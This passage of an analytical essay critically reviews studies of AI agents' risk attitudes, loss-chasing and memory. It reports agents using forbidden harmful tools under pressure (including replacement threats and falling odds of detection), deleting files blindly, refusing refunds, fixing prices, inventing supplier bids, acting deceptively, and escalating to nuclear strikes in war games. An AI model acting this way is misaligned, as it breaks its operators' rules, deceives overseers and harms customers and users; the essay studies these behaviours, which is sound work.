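Dropping a model after seeing the results makes the agreement look stronger than it is. There is probably still some consistency, because if two rankings of six models were unrelated, the chance that you could make their orders match by removing one model would be 26 in 720, or about 3.6%. But one exception in six is a poor result for a safety test, and someone who has tested an agent on investments and wants to use it to fly drones can't know in advance whether it will be an exception like Grok 4.

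Another problem with the drone task is that agents rated the danger after each flight, when they already knew how often they had hit a wall. An agent that flew recklessly and crashed a lot might then rate the course as dangerous, and its aggressive decisions would count as decisions made under high perceived danger. In the other two tasks, agents gave their ratings when they made each decision. This difference might explain some of the disagreement between the drone ranking and the others.

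### Narrower than people, or not

Sun and colleagues also report that the six models fall in a narrow band in the middle of the range for the 100 people. They suggest that post-training pushes models towards an average attitude to risk. If so, replacing many employees with a few models would remove both very cautious and very bold people.

Sample size alone could produce much of this contrast. In samples from the same normally distributed population, the gap between the most cautious and the boldest person is on average about twice as large among 100 people as among six. Noise could add to the difference. Each model completed 100 trials of each task, while people had at most 15 minutes per task, so the estimates for individual people are probably less precise and more spread out. A fair comparison would use standard deviations corrected for this noise.

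Later work by the same group seems to suggest the opposite. Jing Du, who led the research, says in the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* that the team looked for as much variation among models as among people, and found it. He also says that models' attitudes changed significantly after training on human feedback. This would fit the idea that each company's post-training gives its models a particular attitude to risk.

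In the follow-up, the team tested human intuition by giving experts the decision logs of several models, with the names removed, and asking them to rank the models by riskiness. Du reports a "significant perceptual gap", and his colleague Sumit Jha says people often misjudge how much risk a model will take. People misjudged the models even though each model's attitude to risk was consistent from task to task, according to the same project.

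### Rare losses

All the gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues' study have even odds, but most of the failures that worry employers are rare. A model could treat a 50% chance accurately and still treat a 1% chance as 5% or as zero. The ladders also offer only gains or good outcomes of different sizes, so they can't measure loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg's estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

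*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) varied the odds and included losses, but tested gambles on only one model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters. For gains, the model was almost exactly risk neutral and weighted probabilities at face value. Its loss aversion was 1.54. Its estimated weighting curve for losses treats a 50% chance as about 48% but would treat a 1% chance as about 2.5%, so an even-odds ladder would barely show the distortion.

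The estimates of loss aversion are fragile. When Corazzini and colleagues told the model that it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, its loss aversion was 0.80 in both cases, about half the original figure. They were studying gender and found no difference, but the drop matters more to anyone choosing an agent. The model had been mildly loss averse, and with either persona it gave losses less weight than gains.

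A ladder for the database agent should therefore use the odds and losses that the agent will face. Suppose running the change untested has a 1% chance of costing the company $150,000, and testing it first causes a delay that also costs money. The experimenter raises the cost of the delay from $500 to $5,000 in small steps and records where the agent stops testing. A risk-neutral agent stops at $1,500, the average loss from skipping the test. An agent that treated 1% as 2.5% but was otherwise neutral would keep testing until the delay cost about $3,700. One that stopped at $800 would be taking risks that lose the company money on average.

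The agent's result still needs to be compared with a human one, and none of these studies provides quite the right comparison. Mikaelson and colleagues tested no people, and Corazzini and colleagues compared their model with estimates published in 1992 from different gambles. Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same three tasks, but people used maps and charts on a screen while the models read text, which could affect how much danger each saw. The company can avoid the problem by giving its own database engineers the same ladder as the agent, with the same wording and amounts.

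## Test whether past losses change later choices

Mikaelson and colleagues asked each question on their ladder in a fresh conversation, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent that lost records one day would choose differently the next. Anyone who makes the argument from missing stakes assumes that it wouldn't, because the argument includes remembered losses among the restraints that people have and agents lack.

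A past loss can affect a later choice by giving people evidence about the odds. It can also change what people choose when they already know the odds, as it did for the healthy players in Shiv and colleagues' investment task. Any written record can supply evidence, so the premise about memory adds something only if remembered losses affect people beyond the evidence they contain and if records don't affect agents in the same way.

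### Past losses in people

In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had experienced different stock market returns over their lives. Those who had experienced low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did invested a smaller fraction of their money in them. Recent returns had more influence than distant ones.

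Anybody can look up the returns of the 1930s, so people who lived through that decade had little information that others lacked. They seem to have given those losses more weight because they had experienced them. But they were also more pessimistic about future returns, so at least part of the effect of that experience was on their beliefs.

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990) that people who had just won money were more willing to gamble. After a loss, they were usually less willing, unless the gamble gave them a chance to win back what they had lost. An employee who caused last week's outage might therefore refuse the next risky change, or she might make one that could recover the lost time.

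People also choose differently depending on how they learn the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, described pairs of gambles to some people and let others learn about them by drawing outcomes. One choice was between 3 for certain and an 80% chance of 4. Of the people who read the description, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who drew outcomes. Those who drew outcomes chose as if the 20% chance of getting nothing mattered less, partly because many had drawn too few outcomes to see that result often.

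### Why a short record misleads

Suppose a bet pays 1 nineteen times in twenty and loses 30 the other time. Its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55. The chance of seeing no loss in ten trials is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the average result is then 1. The chance of seeing exactly one loss is about 32%, and the average is then −2.1, almost four times as bad as the expected value. More losses lower the average further, so no set of ten trials can average close to −0.55. The chance of seeing no loss doesn't fall below 5% until there have been 59 trials.

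A short record can also make a good bet look bad. If the rare loss is 10 instead of 30, the bet gains 0.45 on average, but ten trials with one loss average −0.1. Someone who quits at that point never sees the later results that would have corrected her mistake, while someone who keeps playing a bad bet after ten wins will eventually see the loss.

A short history can therefore mislead even an agent that has nothing like a human reaction to losing. To test for such a reaction, we have to tell the agent the odds or give it a record long enough to determine them.

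### Where an agent keeps its losses

Past losses can reach an agent's choice through three kinds of memory:

- Its weights hold habits learned from other people's accounts of losses and from penalties in training, but nothing from its losses on the job.
- Its context may include a complete list of its earlier results.
- Saved notes last from one session to the next. The agent or another program writes them, and software puts some of them into a later context.

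An agent's notes on past results, unlike a list of those results, depend on how the agent interprets them. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) includes both kinds of memory in a version of the Iowa Gambling Task. One agent reads every earlier reward and penalty. Another keeps a short memory and is prompted to update it with a plan that "accounts for your mistake". In a game of chance, a penalty may not mean the player made a mistake, so the second agent's notes could contain an error that isn't in the results.

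To measure the effect of memory, researchers also need to test the same agent without memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a paper on safety risks in agents with memory, uses a baseline called NullMemory that retrieves nothing from earlier interactions.

### Descriptions and histories

Models show a gap similar to the one Hertwig and colleagues found in people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles, each with a version for gains and one for losses. One pair offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. Some questions stated the payoffs and probabilities, while others instead listed 20 or 100 past payoffs that the researchers had simulated from the same gambles. The models and people hadn't won or lost any of these payoffs themselves, so the experiment tests how they use a record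 as information.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the choices that maximize average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. But conversational models didn't choose much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human choices most closely, with a correlation of 0.42.

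Replacing descriptions with histories had little effect on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but a larger one on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversational models moved much further from expected value and became more like people. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also changed considerably. People's choices, by contrast, moved closer to expected value.

The conversational models seem to have struggled to work out averages from the lists. Ge and colleagues fitted a decisiveness parameter, which is near zero when a model chooses at random and high when it reliably picks the option it values more. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the parameter fell from 221 to about 5 for gains and from 244 to 23 for losses. These estimates are rough, but the drops are large. A stronger reaction to losses wouldn't explain why the model's choices between gains became more random too.

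Some of the gap could also come from the histories themselves. In one pair of options, a 33% chance of 100 is worth 33 on average and a 34% chance of 96 is worth 32.64. If we draw 20 outcomes from each, the first option has the higher average only about 54% of the time. A chooser who averaged both histories perfectly would therefore often disagree with one who read the true odds.

Ge and colleagues compared open models that differed mainly in their training and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning were in the expected-value group. A company that uses a conversational model for its database should therefore calculate the failure rate itself and give it to the model, instead of pasting in the log.

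### Learning from one's own penalties

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people in Xi'an, China, 120 for each of three tasks. The models and people built up their own records through their choices. The people averaged about 19 years old, and part of their pay depended on their scores.

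The first task was an 80-round version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that Bechara and colleagues used with brain-damaged patients. Li and colleagues replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs to make it harder for models to rely on what they had read about the game. All five models scored higher than people. In the last ten rounds, people still opened a bad chest 38% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 3% of the time.

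They then fitted a model of learning in which a chest's value changes each round:

new value = A × old value + value of the latest outcome, if the player opened that chest

A smaller A makes old outcomes fade faster. The table shows the average estimates of A and loss aversion (λ), and the share of an outcome's weight that remains after ten rounds (A¹⁰).

| Chooser | A | Weight left after ten rounds | λ |
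|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 3% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 21% | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 37% | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 55% | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 80% | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 88% | 1.19 |

Li and colleagues write that people weighed recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did, but their formula implies the opposite. A penalty kept affecting the models long after it had almost stopped affecting people, probably because the prompt listed every earlier round, while people saw only their latest result and a running total. An agent given a full log can therefore keep reacting to a loss for longer than the employee it replaces.

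People's estimated loss aversion varied widely, with a median of 0.59, far below the classic estimate of 2.25. GPT-4o didn't differ significantly from people, and the other four models were more loss averse.

The second task, the Cambridge Gambling Task, removed the need to learn the odds. Players saw ten boxes of two colours, guessed which colour hid a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. Each round was independent, so an earlier loss was no evidence about the next. People bet more when the odds were better, while the models changed their bets much less. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, and Claude bet more than 60%. GPT-4o generally bet less than half, and Gemini bet less than 30%. According to the fitted risk parameters, GPT-4o and Gemini were more risk averse than people, and the other three were more risk seeking.

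Three of the five models outscored people in this task, GPT-4o about matched them and Gemini did worse. Li and colleagues' benchmark is an "optimal" strategy of always betting 95% of the player's points on the likelier colour. This gives the highest average score, but when six boxes are one colour and four are the other, each bet has a 40% chance of losing nearly all those points. A model can therefore come close to the benchmark by taking risks that few employers would want.

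DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had the highest loss aversion in the first task, where they had to learn which chests were bad, and placed the largest bets in the second, where they knew the odds. We would expect this if past losses affected their choices mainly by giving them information.

In the third task, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. DeepSeek-R1 scored as well as people did, and four other models scored higher. Most of those four models' mistakes came from sticking to the old rule, whereas most of people's mistakes were of other kinds. An agent can therefore rely too heavily on past results when conditions change.

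These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Li and colleagues tested different wordings and personas only on GPT-4o, and its choices stayed broadly the same.

### Raising the stakes after a loss

Gamblers chase losses when they bet more to win back what they have lost. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked for loss chasing in six models playing a simulated slot machine. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average.

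When every bet had to be $10, models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5% for Gemma 2 9B to 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. After one loss, the share of their money that models bet rose by an average of 58% when they chose the amount, compared with 10% when the bet was fixed.

The 58% figure overstates how much the models chased their losses. If a model with $100 bets $30, loses, and bets $30 again, the share of its remaining money that it bets rises from 30% to 43%. That is a relative increase of 43%, although the bet is the same size. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. Their measure also counts any decrease as zero, so even random changes in the size of the bet would look like an increase. But the share also rose by 28% after wins, when repeating the same bet would have lowered it, so the models were betting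 more at least some of the time.

A second experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when its bet was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose a bet of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. With the fixed bet, it usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change its bet, it played for about 16 rounds. Playing a losing game for longer causes more bankruptcies even if the bets never grow, so the experiment mainly shows that the model kept playing after losses when it could change its bet.

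What a model learns from losing can't justify continuing to bet. If it knows the odds, it learns nothing new from a loss and should have stopped at the start. If it doesn't know them, a loss is a reason to think the machine is worse than it seemed. Continuing looks more like the attempts to break even that Thaler and Johnson saw in people, and five of the six models used more language about recovering losses when they could choose their bets.

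Models could produce the same behaviour by copying gamblers in human text. Lee and colleagues tested a narrower kind of copying by showing models an example game in which the player kept raising the bet. The example increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. Telling models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed bets in every model that showed one.

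Lee and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't say whether the models chased losses more than people would. The six models they tested are all small or now old. Even among these, the effect of letting a model change its bet varied widely. It raised the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 1% to 15% in Gemma 2 9B.

### Lessons from bad luck

The slot-machine players had their losses in their contexts. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested saved notes on 11 models, using 256 imaginary jobs such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each job could use either of two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other:

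1. The model read about a previous run that had used one of the tools. The experimenter decided in advance whether that run succeeded or failed.
2. The model wrote a lesson for future runs, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents.
3. In a new session, the same model read the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one saved note. It then chose a tool for the next run.

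One more failure should hardly affect the choice between these tools. If a tool has succeeded in 264 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 88.0% to 87.7%, still well above the worse tool's rate of at most 70%.

After the better tool had failed by chance, models whose saved note was irrelevant chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time. When the note was instead the lesson they had written about the failure, they chose it 11.6% of the time. The lesson added no observations about the tools to those already in the record. When the previous run had succeeded, models given the same lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the effect evidently required both the lesson and the reported failure.

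Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, and the effects in Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were small. The table shows how often the other six models chose it after the chance failure. The last two columns are for lessons written under different instructions. One set reminded the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The other set was the same after success and failure, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change.

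| Model | Lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson with reminder | Lesson from shared instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

In half of the jobs, the record stated that failures were independent, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was about 18 points, but switching there was not clearly a mistake because the tool could have just developed a fault.

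A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. This resembles people's tendency to give more weight to bad events, but ReasoningBank's instructions may be the cause. After a failure, the writer has to provide "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which encourages it to recommend something different. The shared instructions cut the overall rate from 11.6% to 3.1%, although Nakayashiki notes that switching to them changed two things at once.

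These lessons led the agents to take more risk by switching from a reliable tool to an unreliable one. A company that tries to make its agent careful by saving notes about failures could make it less careful instead.

### Memory in live markets

Notes may help over longer periods. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices for about 30 days, making decisions every four hours. Each model traded both with and without a memory where it could save experience and look it up later. The table shows the difference memory made in percentage points, with positive numbers for improvements. Tail loss measures the worst losses, and drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

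| Model | Notes stored | Tail loss | Maximum drawdown | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | +0.13 | −0.10 | −1.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41 | +0.40 | +2.57 | +1.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | +0.05 | +0.06 | −1.32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | +0.83 | +3.30 | +2.91 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | +0.38 | +1.51 | −6.50 |

All five models had smaller tail losses with memory. That would happen by chance about 3% of the time if memory made no difference and the results were independent, but they weren't independent, because all the models traded in the same markets over the same month. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one broad rule, so it can hardly have learned much from past losses. The notes could also have reduced tail losses simply by making agents hold fewer risky assets, which would fit the lower returns of three models. Zhao and colleagues scored how well the models used their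 notes, but those scores don't separate notes about losses from other advice.

Another trading experiment shows why the comparison without memory matters. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), two models made weekly decisions for a simulated year with a memory of earlier risk warnings. The rate of decisions that triggered a risk limit fell from 100% in the first quarter to 76.9% in the last, or from 13 of 13 weekly decisions to 10. The drop could reflect learning or a calmer market.

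### Information or a remembered loss

The strongest recent models seem to use a bare record of a loss almost entirely as information. The models Nakayashiki tested nearly always kept the better tool after it failed, as long as nobody added a lesson to the record. Many people would do the same given a long record, but people also react to losses that give them no new information, as the healthy players did when they stopped betting on a favourable coin. None of these experiments clearly shows a model becoming more cautious than the odds justify because of a loss.

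Two results can't be explained only by the information that past losses provide, and in both the models took more risk. Some older models kept betting after losses in a game they should have left, and some current models abandoned a good tool after reading a note they had written about its failure. The second result resembles the way people can draw too much from one bad experience. But this effect depends heavily on the instructions for writing the note, and a company can correct or delete a note, which it can't do with an employee's memory.

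So agents do have records of past losses, but they may lack the extra caution that losses can produce in people. That caution would have protected the company from some bad changes but also stopped some good ones.

The company can test its own agent by giving it four versions of the ladder of delay costs, all stating the same 1% chance of a $150,000 loss. The first version includes no history. The second adds a log of 300 changes with three failures, one of them last week. The third adds an account of last week's outage and the trouble it caused, and the fourth replaces that account with a lesson the agent wrote. An agent that uses losses only as information should stop testing at the same cost of delay in all four. For comparison, the company could give the first three versions to engineers who have been through an outage and to engineers who haven't.

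## Check whether measured attitudes predict what agents do

The questions in the ladder of delay costs include the chance of failure, the cost of failure and the option of testing first. At work, the same agent gets a ticket saying that customers are complaining about a slow orders page. It might answer every question on the ladder sensibly and still run an untested change at work, because nothing in the ticket shows that it faces the same gamble.

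### From a gamble to an action

An agent's attitude to risk can affect what it does only after it has noticed a danger, judged how serious it is and thought of an alternative. Suppose the database agent notices the danger in 90% of risky changes, recognises how serious it is in 80% of those, and then thinks of testing on a copy 90% of the time. It then faces the choice on the ladder in only about 65% of risky changes (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Even if it always tests when it gets that far, it will run the other 35% untested, and nobody could predict that from its answers on the ladder.

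A lottery also ends after one choice, so it doesn't test when an agent will give up if it can try again after failing. Small changes in the set-up can greatly change when a model stops, as they did when Llama 3.1 8B played the simulated slot machine.

### Four questions about a risky act

Suppose the agent runs the change and deletes the records. Before anyone blames missing fear or a missing reputation, they should ask four questions:

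1. Did the agent know of the danger? If the log showed that similar changes had failed and the agent never opened it, a frightened person who hadn't opened it would have made the same mistake.
2. Did the agent's goal reward the act? An agent told to close as many tickets as it can has a reason to skip the test, whatever it feels.
3. Was a safer option available? If the test server was down, the agent could only run the change untested or leave the work undone.
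4. Would a person in the same position have refused? The person needs the same tools, information, instructions and deadline. If most engineers would also have run the change, there is no difference to explain.

A lack of fear or reputation is a strong candidate for explaining an agent's risky choice only if the agent knew of the danger, had no reward for ignoring it, and had a safer option that people would have taken. Even then, other explanations are possible. For example, GPT-4 cheated on request more often than people did, which may be because it was trained to follow instructions. To decide between such explanations, an experimenter has to change one condition and keep the others the same.

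Several of the Iowa patients could say which decks were bad and still chose them. Agents may do something similar, so testing what they know may not be enough to predict what they choose.

### Forbidden tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) made sure that the agents knew of the danger. In each scenario, an agent has a job in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or self-proliferation (copying itself or gathering resources without permission). It has two simulated tools, either of which would finish the job if it worked. Its instructions forbid one and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault.

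The agent starts without any pressure, then gets up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. The first comes from a sender such as an automated notification system, and the last from a sender such as a board member. After each message, the agent has up to 12 turns to write, use tools or abandon the task. In one series, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. Other series concern money, scarce computing resources, promises of more power, threats to replace the agent, and a falling chance of getting caught. Combining 979 scenarios with these six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

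The score is the share of tasks in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at least once. For the last column, the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the description and the warnings. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode".

| Model | No pressure | Up to 12 pressure messages | Up to 12 messages, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
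| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so they evidently had the information, at least when asked. The effect of the name suggests that they often didn't use that information when choosing a tool. An agent that weighed the harm described in its instructions would have had no reason to change its choice because of the name.

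The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% may be due partly or wholly to repetition, because the agents also had more chances to use the tool, up to thirteen counting the round without pressure. GPT-4o used the tool in 4.7% of tasks in the first round. Thirteen rounds at that rate would bring the total to as much as 46.5%, and its final score was 46.1%. The total would be lower if GPT-4o was more likely to use the tool in some tasks than in others. By the same calculation, repetition alone could in principle account for the scores of eleven of the twelve models. The exception is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 78% when repetition would produce at most 39%, so either the pressure or the mounting errors must have changed its behaviour. Pressure may well have affected the other eleven too, but measuring its effect would require a comparison group of agents that got twelve neutral reminders.

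Two of the six kinds of pressure are directly relevant to the argument that agents have nothing at stake. An agent that didn't care about its future should ignore a threat of replacement, and one that didn't care about its reputation should ignore the odds of getting caught. Sehwag and colleagues found that all six kinds increased use of the forbidden tool. But every series of messages also came with extra chances to use the tool and extra errors, so the increases don't establish that the agents cared about their future or reputation.

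The set-up also left the agents no safe way to finish the job. A person whose approved tool failed thirteen times, while the board demanded results within the hour, might break the rule too. Sehwag and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid harmful acts less reliably under acute stress. But we would need people's scores on the same tasks to say which of these models is more reckless than a person.

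### Comparing gamblers with agents

Some of these models also appear in the gambling experiments, which allows a rough check on whether their choices between gambles predict their actions. When Payne wrote his gambles in mathematical notation and made GPT-4o and o3 choose, both took the sure option every time, but in PropensityBench, GPT-4o used the forbidden tool more than four times as often as o3.

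In another pair of models, the one that bet more was the more restrained agent. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, o4-mini bet about 90% of its points whatever the odds, while GPT-4o generally bet less than half. As agents, o4-mini used the forbidden tool 15.8% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GPT-4o. When the tool had a harmless name, the two rates were almost equal.

These pairs are too few to show that gambles never predict actions. Using a forbidden tool is also only partly a matter of risk, because an agent may avoid it simply to follow the rules. But someone who chose between GPT-4o and o4-mini based on how they gambled would have picked the one that broke the rule more often.

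METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave little weight to benchmarks of this type when it assessed the risks from agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to do so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This pattern looks more like a strong drive to finish the task than a general preference for risk.

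### Agents that don't look first

In a different experiment, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) let the agents discover the danger for themselves. *Just Do It!?* describes their tests of computer-use agents, which read a computer's screen and operate its mouse and keyboard. They gave nine models 90 tasks on a virtual machine and looked for what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context.

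The tasks were of three types, with 30 of each. Some instructions seemed harmless until the agent saw the material involved, such as a request to post the contents of a file that contained a threat. Others were ambiguous. One asked the agent to tidy a directory by running a script, but the directory contained two scripts, and agents often guessed which to run from the names and deleted every file. The rest were contradictory or impossible, such as a request to protect confidential files by letting every user read and change them.

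On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind goal-directedness, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5%. Small models did less damage mainly because they were less competent. For example, Llama 3.2 11B showed blind goal-directedness in 88.8% of tasks but completed the undesired action in only 17.7%.

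These rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. A language model scored the runs, though it agreed with human judges on 93.75% of a sample of 48.

The script task shows why an agent's attitude to gambles can be irrelevant. The agent could have opened both files and seen what they did, but it didn't, so it never learned that it was choosing between a safe action and a disastrous one. Some people would open the files first, perhaps because they once lost files of their own by not looking, but many others run scripts without reading them.

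In other tasks, the agent did see the problem. One o4-mini agent wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then set the insecure ones anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk, but tried to create it because the user had asked. Either fear or a stronger habit of questioning requests might have stopped them.

One way to compare these explanations is to change the agents' instructions. When Shayegani and colleagues asked the agents to pause before each step and consider whether to continue, blind goal-directedness fell from 84.4% to 44.4% in GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% in Claude Opus 4. Other models improved less. The instruction gave the agents no feelings or reputation, which means that much of their earlier behaviour in these tasks must have had a cause that a reminder could change. In the tasks where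 the behaviour persisted, the agents may have lacked some other restraint.

### The vending machine

An agent can also take a risk because doing so helps it reach its goal. When Soltes and Jung had 20 models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, they neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the agents deliberately refused refunds and fixed prices to make more money.

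Suppose a business owes a customer $3, and one in twenty customers who are refused payment stops making purchases that would have earned the business another $40. Refusing saves $3 and costs an average of $2, so an agent that counts only profit refuses. An agent that feared angry customers might pay, but so might an agent without fear whose goal included treating customers fairly.

A lack of fear can't explain why the agents began to dismiss refund requests once reasoning cost them money, because they lacked fear before the charge too. The change fits Soltes's view that agents repeat human short-sightedness under similar constraints, since a busy manager might also dismiss such requests.

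Price-fixing is a better place to look for the effects of having nothing personal at stake, since human managers who collude risk fines and, in some countries, prison. But people who collude in a simulation don't face prosecution either, so a fair test would need to impose fines in the game and deduct them from people's real pay. If people then stopped colluding and the agents continued, the agents might be ignoring a penalty that restrains people. If both stopped, the fines would have deterred the agents even though they don't feel fear.

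A separate vending simulation gives another reason not to predict an agent's behavior from its choices between gambles. In Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 often gave up part of the average payoff for certainty. Yet it invented supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182 in a test by the company Andon Labs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Its caution about lotteries evidently did not make it honest in business, though lying carried no risk if suppliers in the simulation never punished false bids.

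### Nuclear crises

The most dramatic evidence that AI agents lack fear comes from a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not its number on Payne's escalation scale.

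At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes or higher in 95% of games, and the level of strategic nuclear threats or higher in 76%. The table gives the rates for each model.

| Model | Tactical strike level or higher | Strategic threat level or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

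These figures overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Payne's scale places threats against cities above tactical strikes, so a model that only made such a threat counts as having passed the tactical level. The game also included random accidents that replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. Such accidents started both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

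Still, no leader chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that models may lack the intense fear that he thinks influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and that people's restraint may be weaker than it appears, since these weapons have existed for only 80 years.

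The rules of the game explain much of the escalation without reference to feelings. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but dead civilians didn't count against the winner. The models could see past actions and their results, so they could learn that escalating worked better than conceding. There was a safer option on every turn, but it usually meant losing territory.

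The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, leaders read that "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, on the fourth turn of this scenario. It may have felt no horror, but it also did roughly what the briefing recommended.

GPT-5.2 provides the best test of the two explanations. It reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. If the appearances were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. They weren't quite independent, because the model played itself in one game, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. The model had the same feelings, or lack of them, in both sets of games, so missing fear can't explain the difference.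 The deadline can, because a leader who is behind on the last turn will lose anyway, and the game doesn't make a nuclear defeat any worse than a conventional one. A manager who takes a long shot because she will otherwise lose her job is in the same position.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which could explain some of the change. Either way, the cause lies in the situation. Sun and colleagues ranked GPT-5.2 the most aggressive of six models in their triage and investment tasks. Nobody could have predicted from that ranking that it would be the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games and use nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

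Fear may still affect the overall level of escalation. Perhaps a frightened person would refuse to use a nuclear weapon under any rules. Payne's games had models play only against one another, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study used older models and a different game, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

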